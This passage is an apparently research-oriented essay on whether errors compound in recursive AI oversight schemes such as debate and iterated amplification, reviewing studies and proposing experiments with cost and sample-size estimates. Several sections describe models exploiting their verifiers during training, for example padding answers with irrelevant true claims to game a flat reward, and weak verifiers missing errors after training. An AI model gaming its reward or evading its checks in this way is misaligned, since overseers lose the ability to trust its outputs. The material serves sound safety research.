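An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Three independent pieces of evidence could form such an argument if any two are enough. When each has a 90% chance of holding up, the conclusion has a 97.2% chance. A proof with ten necessary steps is unstable, since it has only a 35% chance of holding up if each step has a 90% chance. The protocol can't distinguish honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, so it rejects both.

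Requiring stability is close to requiring low transmission of errors. Barnes made this point in the discussion of the post. As she read the definition, a parent's error has to be smaller than the largest error among its parts, which excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected a mistake in their definition of stability that had affected their main theorem. The new definition still requires that small changes at lower levels have no large effect at higher ones, so long proofs probably remain excluded. The protocol therefore provides no evidence that errors stay small in arguments where they could accumulate, because it works by rejecting those arguments.

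Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She said the work doesn't solve the original examples, because the difficulty was always accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggested that most people who knew about the problem should consider the work a significant advance if the only remaining risk is that honest arguments fail. The disagreement seems to depend on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

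The protocol also assumes that Alice can answer her own subclaims correctly. Irving said that Bob has to know what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against. Training has to settle into a state where neither player can do much better, which no experiment has yet shown for this protocol. Judges also have to recognise whether evidence is independent. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that evidence can look independent but come from the same source. Three newspaper reports on the bridge may all rely on one engineer's statement, in which case the 97.2% above is really 90%.

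### What training changes

Training can make a verifier's measured error rate out of date even if the verifier never changes. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims in a model's answers are false, and the verifier catches 19 of them. If training removes those 19, the model is left with 80 true claims and one false one. Its answers are much better, but the verifier's miss rate on false claims has risen from 5% to 100%, so checking the answers again with the same verifier would not catch the remaining one. If that kind of false claim earns more reward than a true claim would, training will make it more common.

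Models trained with flat rewards adapt to the way they are scored. As described earlier, some learned to add true but irrelevant claims or to prefer vague ones. These changes mostly exploited the scoring formula rather than wrong verdicts on individual claims, so they are only weak evidence about how quickly the verdicts get worse.

A flat reward can also present its verifier with new kinds of input. In KLCF, Baidu's method, a small model learned to estimate whether a claim is true by training on claims from the original model's answers. As training changes those answers, the small model has to judge claims that are less like the ones it learned from. Shared mistakes can also occur within one level. When Baichuan's program stores a wrong verdict and reuses it, every similar claim gets the same wrong reward.

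In iterated amplification, X learns from its own earlier verdicts. Most flat rewards have no verifier that does this. If X consistently overestimates passenger numbers, H may choose the wrong transit design, and the next version of X will learn that choice as the correct answer. The book-summarising model had a milder problem of this kind when it had to merge its own summaries at the higher levels.

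Kim and colleagues found an effect that could make such a loop worse. They graded other models using one model's answers as the answer key. This judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge from an earlier round of amplification could therefore penalise its successor for an improvement.

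Yudkowsky had raised a related worry in his exchange with Christiano. He imagined a Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to predict the first one's state after 100 steps, run it further from there, and repeat. Nothing outside the system measures whether the moves are getting better, so it can't improve beyond the point where its own evaluations of moves stop changing. AlphaGo, which Christiano often compared with amplification, doesn't have this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won.

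Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. That is less certain for an imperfect copy trained on answers that earlier copies helped to produce.

### Good parts and a good whole

Yudkowsky's more general objection was that a system made of well-intentioned people doesn't have to be well-intentioned. He compared HCH to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. That person can't use the room to order a favourite dish. Similarly, helpers who each see only a fragment of a harmful plan could carry it out without any of them understanding it.

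Christiano replied that his argument had always depended on combining agents without adding harmful optimisation, not on good parts making a good whole. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still introduce such optimisation by accident, for example by running a search for whatever wins their approval, and that the scheme would then be "back to square one".

Yudkowsky also proposed a test in which agents each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He doubted that any number of them, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, unless they were blindly running someone else's program. Christiano said the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed and run the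 experiment.

The Towers of Hanoi result doesn't settle this. The model didn't have to understand much in any single call, but the researchers supplied the strategy, so the result fits Yudkowsky's picture of agents running someone else's program at least as well as it fits Christiano's. Claim-level training is even less relevant, because an extractor that has read the whole answer splits it into claims.

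They agreed more about imitation. Yudkowsky saw real promise in copying a trustworthy person exactly, since the copy would be equally trustworthy, but thought this would take a dangerously powerful AI. A copy that is merely good doesn't come with that guarantee. Developers can test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but they can't tell from that test whether it also uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He relied instead on a smarter overseer that inspects the agent's reasoning for such side effects, and on finding in advance the situations in which an agent would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

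In the meantime, he expected imperfect copies to make many ordinary mistakes, which could make the system much less useful without making it work against the user. If he is right, a test of compounding should count ordinary and harmful errors separately, because voting might reduce one much more than the other. He also thought a method that made AI even ten times slower would almost certainly fail against its competitors, which limits how much voting and checking a developer could use.

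### Is a tree of helpers a bureaucracy?

In a later online discussion comparing HCH with real organisations, one critic who had worked in and around bureaucracies argued that people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail. In the critic's experience, most people in bureaucracies mean well, so giving everyone the same unselfish values wouldn't fix them. The critic thought the main shortage was of clean ways to divide up problems, and that people rarely find new ones.

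The critic's other point was that the results are hard to judge. Someone who can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery usually can't tell who else could judge it either, so delegating the choice only moves the problem. Misunderstandings at the top are just as hard to repair. In software companies, staff often build the wrong thing even when the manager has explained the whole problem without splitting it.

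A defender of HCH replied that people in a bureaucracy don't all share the same values and can put only limited effort into correcting errors, whereas an idealised tree could devote over 99% of its effort to it. Instead of splitting the question, the person at the top could pass it unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another, and each helper could look up the context of its question. The defender also assumed that H would be a carefully chosen team with good tools. But a trained system couldn't support such elaborate structures, and the defender conceded that the case was harder to make for one.

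The critic still objected that if the answer to every difficulty is "the humans can just do X", the scheme depends on a long list of things that nobody has written down. A team that doesn't know which questions it is failing to ask won't find out by watching the tree work. The defender thought that a good team would probably discover what it needed, and that people are in the system because nobody can write the list in advance.

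The comparison with bureaucracies seems fair about lost context and badly divided tasks, both of which also appeared in the experiments on summaries and fact-checking. It seems less fair about how much checking is possible, at least for the idealised tree, though the defender's many teams help only if they overlook different things.

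## Experiments that would test compounding directly

None of the studies described so far planted errors at one level of a nested tree and followed them upward. The four experiments proposed in this section would do this and go further. Several borrow a technique from an existing study, but nobody appears to have run any of them in full.

The first three experiments can share the same material. Researchers would invent some bridges, write down the facts about each one, and have a program turn the facts into inspection reports, letters and newspaper articles. For each bridge they would write a root claim, such as "a design fault caused the collapse", and a tree of subclaims. Because they wrote the facts first, they would know the right verdict on every claim.

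### Planting errors in a flat check

The first experiment splits each root claim once, into ten subclaims. The parent, a language model, reads a verdict on each subclaim and then judges the root claim. The researchers start with correct verdicts and reverse a random share of them. They keep the claims, the splits, the model and its instructions the same, and measure how often the parent is wrong.

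This experiment measures the composition error directly when no errors are planted, and the other settings measure transmission. The table shows the expected results under rule A, where parents double the error they receive, and rule B, where they add their own mistakes but pass on only two fifths of the error they receive.

| Planted leaf error | Parent's error, rule A | Parent's error, rule B |
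|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 30% | 14% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% |

The two rules give the same result at 5% and clearly different results at 15%. If the parent's error rises by at least one percentage point for each added point of leaf error, that would be evidence for compounding. A much smaller rise would be evidence against it, at least at this level.

Akhter and colleagues used a similar design, but they tested each labelling model at only one error rate and always gave the parent evidence as well as labels. The proposed experiment should therefore include a version in which the parent sees only the labels, as a parent high in a tree might.

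Planting exactly one wrong verdict at a time would also help, because it would show which subclaims can change the parent's verdict and how often they do. If two wrong verdicts together change the parent's verdict more than twice as often as one does, the relation isn't linear, and the slope measured at low error rates will underestimate the effect of high ones.

The kind of error probably matters too. Researchers could plant equal numbers of wrong "unverified" verdicts and wrong "true" or "false" verdicts to see which do more harm. They should also compare random errors with errors copied from a real verifier, because a real verifier's mistakes tend to fall on the difficult subclaims, and the root claim may depend most on those.

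### Why the slope may change higher up

Even if the first experiment finds a transmission of 0.4, that figure may not hold at the third level, where parents no longer work with simple facts.

Errors may also cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in step-by-step reasoning, 3.1% of the steps after a correct step contained an error, compared with 8.9% of the steps after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout, about 3.3% of all steps would contain an error, so the dependence hardly changes the total, but it makes several errors in a row more likely. A parent that can reach the right answer despite one wrong verdict out of ten may not be able to do so with three.

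These figures don't show that one error caused the next, since a hard problem can produce a run of errors by itself. Planting errors avoids this difficulty because the researchers decide where they go. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this method on a long chain of steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

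To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as that share rose, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had. Accuracy was also somewhat below its starting level when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the record lowered it too. Earlier errors also made larger models less accurate, but not models that reason before answering.

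Seeing mistakes raised the rate of new mistakes, so composition error wasn't constant. This effect may be weaker in a tree, because a parent reads a few short answers rather than a long record of its own mistakes. Researchers could check by planting a wrong verdict on a subclaim that has no bearing on the root claim. If the parent's error still rises, wrong verdicts cause errors in some way besides supplying false information.

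A transmission slightly below 1 gives little protection. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyse a process that applies the same operation repeatedly, with a chance ε of a new mistake at each step and a chance of at most r of recovering from an old one. If recovery happens at exactly that rate, the error follows the straight-line rule:

e′ = ε + (1 − ε − r) · e

The error levels off at ε / (ε + r). If ε is 2% and r is 0.5%, transmission is 0.975 and the error levels off at 80%. The simplest precaution is to repeat the planting at every level of a real tree by reversing some of the verdicts that parents at that level receive.

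### The same claims at five depths

The second experiment directly compares trees of different depths. Each root claim rests on the same 32 leaves at every depth, and only the levels between the leaves and the root change.

| Tree depth | Parts per split, from the top down | Leaf verdicts | Parent verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 2 | 32 | 21 | 53 |
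| 4 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 32 | 29 | 61 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 32 | 31 | 63 |

One experiment would compare trees of different depths, using the same model for every verdict and allowing each tree as many tokens as the deepest one. The shallower trees would use their leftover tokens to repeat verdicts and take a majority vote. For comparison, the same model would also judge each root claim with all the documents available, under the same token limit. If the error rate on root claims rose with depth, that would be evidence for compounding, while a level or falling rate would be evidence against it.

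Either the deepest tree or a flat tree could be more accurate, even if the root verdict is right only when every step is right. Suppose each leaf verdict and each parent verdict in the deepest tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The root verdict is then wrong 47% of the time. With the same error rates, a flat tree's root verdict is wrong only 28% of the time, because the flat tree has one parent and the deepest tree has 31. But combining 32 verdicts at once may produce many more mistakes. If that step goes wrong more than about 27% of the time, the flat tree is less accurate than the deepest tree.

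Votes could hide compounding in the shallow trees or make up for a weak parent, so the researchers should also run a version with one verdict per claim. The equal-budget version would help developers decide how to use a fixed amount of computation, but the version without votes is better evidence about the effect of depth.

One drawback of keeping the leaves the same is that parents in deeper trees combine fewer parts. A second sweep could use three parts per split at every depth and let the number of leaves grow from 3 to 243. The larger claims would be harder for any verifier, so the useful measure would be how much worse the tree does than the model that reads everything.

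Researchers could save some work by adapting a program that already splits text recursively. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one that checks written solutions to problems. It cuts a solution into two consecutive parts, keeps cutting those parts up to a chosen maximum depth, and looks for errors in every piece, including the whole solution. This could show whether judges notice more errors in smaller pieces. But the program pools the errors it finds, so no verdict depends on another, and the model may stop splitting early. To study compounding, researchers would have to add parent steps that combine the verdicts on their parts, and force every branch to the intended depth.

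These experiments would also need far more than the 20 questions per setting that Wang used, and a scoring program that accepts correct answers in any format.

### Finding the level where errors arise

A final error rate doesn't show where a tree went wrong. Dziri and colleagues compared every intermediate result in a model's written work with the correct one, on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. They counted a local error when the model computed a step wrongly from correct inputs, a propagation error when it computed correctly from a wrong input, and a restoration error when the result was right despite a faulty computation.

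GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3 got almost all the early steps fully correct, but the share of fully correct steps fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. These models are old, so the counting method is now more useful than the numbers.

*Faith and Fate* classifies a correct computation on a wrong input as a propagation error, even if the result happens to be right. In a tree of verdicts, that case must be counted separately to measure transmission, because a parent that reaches the right verdict despite receiving a wrong one has stopped the error. The researchers should therefore record, for each parent, whether all the verdicts it received were right and whether its own verdict was right.

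*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier measurement that resembles composition error. When a model could answer every subquestion, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Letting the model write and answer follow-up questions narrowed this gap.

Counting alone can't distinguish a bad parent from a hard claim. To tell them apart, researchers can replace verdicts with gold labels one level at a time and rerun every level above it. Akhter and colleagues did this at one level. The next table gives the two rules' predictions for the earlier four-level tree with a 5% leaf error.

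| Level replaced with gold labels | Final error, rule A | Final error, rule B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.1% |
| Leaves | 0% | 13.0% |
| First level above the leaves | 0% | 12.5% |
| Second level | 0% | 11.2% |
| Third level | 0% | 8.0% |

Under rule A, all the error starts at the leaves, so correcting the leaves removes it. Under rule B, most of the error comes from the last parent and remains even when everything below that parent is correct. In a real tree, the drop from one row to the next shows how much error the newly corrected level was contributing. If the error barely changed until the researchers corrected the third level, they would know that the parents at that level were the main source.

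Two studies have traced errors without replacing anything. Reppert and colleagues at Ought recorded every call in programs that answer questions about scientific papers. If a program named the wrong placebo for a drug trial, they could see whether it had picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. They then repaired the failing step to improve the programs, but this did not measure how errors spread.

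*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) split a tax task among models in five ways, from wide assignments to narrow ones, and traced each wrong result to the earliest subtask that failed. In the widest arrangement, 30 of 49 wrong results began with the choice of jurisdiction. In the narrowest, 39 of 46 began at the last step, where a model had to reconcile the earlier results. Two of the arrangements in between had the fewest wrong results, 34 each.

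Finer splitting moved many of the errors from the parts to the step that combines them. This way of locating errors stops at the first failure, so it can't show whether later steps would have failed even with correct inputs, but gold-label replacement can. The tax experiment also included arms with matched token budgets, which makes it a useful model for the depth sweep.

### Changing what each judge sees

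In deeper trees, each judge usually sees less of the source, so lost context could look like compounding in the depth sweep. The third experiment varies depth and context separately. It uses depths 1, 3 and 5, and at each depth the parents receive the verdicts alone, the verdicts with one supporting quotation each, or the verdicts with all the documents. All nine combinations use the same root claims and model.

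In half of the document sets, the researchers would hide a fact like the ship's collision with the Calder Bridge. Each leaf verdict would still be correct, but the obvious conclusion from them would be false. The researchers would then measure how often the root verdict is wrong in each half.

If errors grow with depth when parents receive only verdicts, but not when they receive the documents, lost context is the main cause. If errors grow equally in both cases, the parents are combining verdicts badly or passing on wrong ones. If depth makes no difference in any of the nine combinations, that would count against both explanations.

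In Ought's work with film reviews, a rebuttal of about 300 characters instead of 200 would sometimes have been enough to correct a misleading quotation, but in other cases the necessary hints were spread over the whole review. Testing only 200 and 300 characters might therefore make context seem hardly to matter. Experiments should vary both the amount of context and the distance between a supporting sentence and the fact that undermines it.

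Longer inputs can change a model's accuracy whatever they contain. As a control, some parents should receive the same amount of text from documents about a different bridge.

Another version would let parents ask questions, as H can in amplification, and measure how often they ask about the hidden fact. The researchers should limit the number of questions and count the useless ones, since models in Wang's runs kept checking answers they already had.

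### Training on verifiers of different depth

The first three experiments use fixed models. The fourth tests what happens when a model is trained to give answers that the tree rates highly. Christiano and colleagues trained X to imitate the amplified system, but expected many important applications to involve learning a reward from that system and then training X to maximise it. They left this to future work.

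The proposed task is to write a short account of a bridge from its documents. Three copies of one model train on rewards from verifiers of depth 1, 2 and 3. A fourth copy trains on the true score, which the researchers can compute from the list of facts. All four have the same prompts, number of training steps and budget for each judgement.

The three verifiers should also start with the same error rate on the original model's answers. Otherwise a deeper verifier might do worse because it was less accurate from the beginning. The researchers could add votes to the weaker verifiers until the rates match.

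Researchers would compare each model's reward with its true score on new bridges at regular intervals. If the gap between reward and true score widened faster under deeper verifiers, that would be evidence that errors compound under training. Growth at the same rate under all three verifiers, or more slowly under the deeper ones, would be evidence against it. A rising reward with a falling true score would show that the model had learned to exploit its verifier.

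The copy trained on true scores is a ceiling, an idea taken from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where strong models learn from the labels of weaker ones. That paper measures how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling a strong model recovers. A version for this experiment could start from the untrained model:

share recovered = (score with verifier − score before training) / (score with true reward − score before training)

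If true scores start at 60% and reach 80% with the true reward, a model that reaches 74% has recovered 0.7 of the possible gain and one that reaches 66% has recovered 0.3.

After training, the researchers should plant errors again, this time in verdicts on the trained models' answers. If transmission has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, the original measurement no longer describes the system. The researchers would also need several training runs per verifier. Testing one trained model on a thousand questions reduces the uncertainty about that model, but can't show whether a second run would give the same result.

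### Verifiers that learn from earlier verifiers

The last part of this experiment repeats the step that makes amplification recursive. The first verifier learns from true labels for single facts. A one-level tree of these verifiers then judges claims that cover two facts, and a second verifier learns to give the same verdicts without the tree. A tree of second verifiers then judges claims that cover four facts, and so on.

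The experiment trains three series of verifiers over repeated rounds. The first trains on all of the tree's verdicts, the second only on verdicts that several separately trained copies agree on, and the third, a control, on true labels. In each round, the researchers compare the error of the tree's verdicts with the error of the verifier trained on them, to see whether training removed or added mistakes. The result would be evidence for compounding if the first series fell further behind the control each round, and evidence against it if the gap levelled off.

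*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes something similar without splitting. In each round, small models were trained on their own answers to slightly harder problems, such as adding longer numbers. In the failed runs, mistakes in one round made the next round's answers worse until accuracy collapsed, which the paper calls an error avalanche.

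In one test on addition, the researchers planted wrong answers in the training data after round 5 or 20 and continued training for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher at round 20. Errors that looked like the model's own, such as a missing digit near the end, did more harm than random numbers. A study that plants only random errors, or only one amount of them, could therefore reach a much too favourable conclusion.

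In maze experiments, models began with paths of up to 9 steps and tried paths one step longer each round. Training on all their own answers led to collapse, but training only on answers that three models agreed on let them reach paths of 30 steps. This filter worked about as well as a perfect check of the answers. However, each maze has exactly one shortest path, so agreement may be less reliable on questions that call for judgement.

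Mistakes that entered the training data also tended to stay. On problems the models had earlier answered wrongly, accuracy fell with further rounds. The models could still do well on harder problems, apparently by treating the wrong examples as exceptions. The proposed experiment would therefore test each verifier both on new claims and on claims that earlier verifiers got wrong.

### Choosing where to run the tests

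All these designs need the right verdict at every node, and few kinds of problem provide it.

| Domain | How researchers know the truth at each node | What the domain leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks each step | Weighing evidence, and conclusions that survive a wrong step |
| Code | Tests run on each function | Faults that the tests miss, and doubts about what the software should do |
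| Synthetic documents | The researchers wrote the facts first | Vague wording, unreliable sources and context that nobody planned |

Mathematics gives the most certain labels. A computer algebra program can check every link in Qasim and colleagues' calculus problems, through up to five levels of nesting. But a proof needs all of its steps, so compounding in mathematics would be weak evidence about compounding in questions like which transit design to choose.

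Code falls in between, since some faults break a whole program and others never matter. Synthetic documents are probably the best place to start because researchers can choose how much each conclusion depends on its parts. They can make some claims depend on every subclaim and others on only most of them. However, the documents may be too tidy, and a model may learn the patterns of the program that generates them.

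Familiar problems are a poor choice in any domain. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may answer from memory without following the intended steps, so longer numbers in a sum don't necessarily mean more steps of work. Dziri and colleagues found that 82.3% of correct answers to problems multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number had at least one mistake in the working.

Researchers can guard against this by asking for verdicts without any evidence. Ought did so with its film claims, and people guessed right on 20 of 51, no better than chance. Accuracy much better than chance would mean the verifier doesn't need the tree.

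None of these domains has a right answer about how to trade money against usefulness. For claims about such tradeoffs, researchers would need panels of experts to label a smaller number of trees, and the experts will sometimes disagree. A small group's failure on a very hard question would also be weak evidence against trees with millions of steps. It makes more sense to test people on questions that a moderately sized tree should be able to answer.

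### How many trees, and at what cost

Ought's accuracies of 65% and 69% show how many trees a depth comparison needs. With different claims in each arm, an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of trees per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.04² ≈ 2,160

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With these values, each arm needs about 2,200 trees. With 49 trees per arm, two depths would have to differ by about 27 points for the difference to have the same 80% chance of being detected.

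Judging the same claims at both depths usually reduces the number. Only claims on which exactly one of the two trees is right help to tell them apart. If d is their share of all claims, then:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.04²

This gives about 490 claims if d is 10% and 980 if it is 20%. If the two trees' mistakes were unrelated, d would be about 44% and pairing wouldn't reduce the number of claims needed. Akhter and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits paired verdicts and counts the claims that only one method got right. They also resampled their claims 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. In a nested tree, researchers should resample whole trees, because the verdicts within one tree aren't independent.

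The planting experiment needs fewer root claims if its leaf error rates are far apart. This matters most when transmission is close to 1, which is the hardest case. If composition error is 2%, telling a transmission of 0.9 from one of 1.1 takes roughly 4,000 root claims per setting with leaf error rates of 5% and 15%, but only about 500 with rates of 0% and 30%, provided the relation between leaf error and root error is a straight line.

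All thresholds should be final before the main test. The tax study, for example, tuned its matched-budget arms on separate cases.

The cost depends mainly on the size of the tree. A full tree with b parts per split and depth D requires this many verdicts:

(b^(D+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

| Parts per split | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
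| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 | 364 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 | 111,111 |

The sweep with 32 leaves has six arrangements, including the model that reads everything, and each has a budget of 63 verdicts per root claim. If each verdict uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost one dollar, a thousand root claims would cost roughly $760. With three parts at every split, the cost would be about $4,400, and with ten parts it would be about $1.3 million.

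Replacing levels with gold labels requires comparatively few extra verdicts. In the depth-five tree with three parts per split, rerunning everything above each corrected level adds 179 verdicts to the original 364.

Training costs more because the verifiers judge so many answers. With 4,000 prompts, eight answers to each, three parts per split and five runs per verifier, the three verifiers would give about nine million verdicts. At the same price, that would cost about $18,000, not including the cost of training the models.

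People are much slower. Ought collected about 7.5 judgements for each step of its larger trees. At that rate, a single depth-five tree with three parts per split would take 2,730 judgements, slightly more than Ought collected in its whole experiment.
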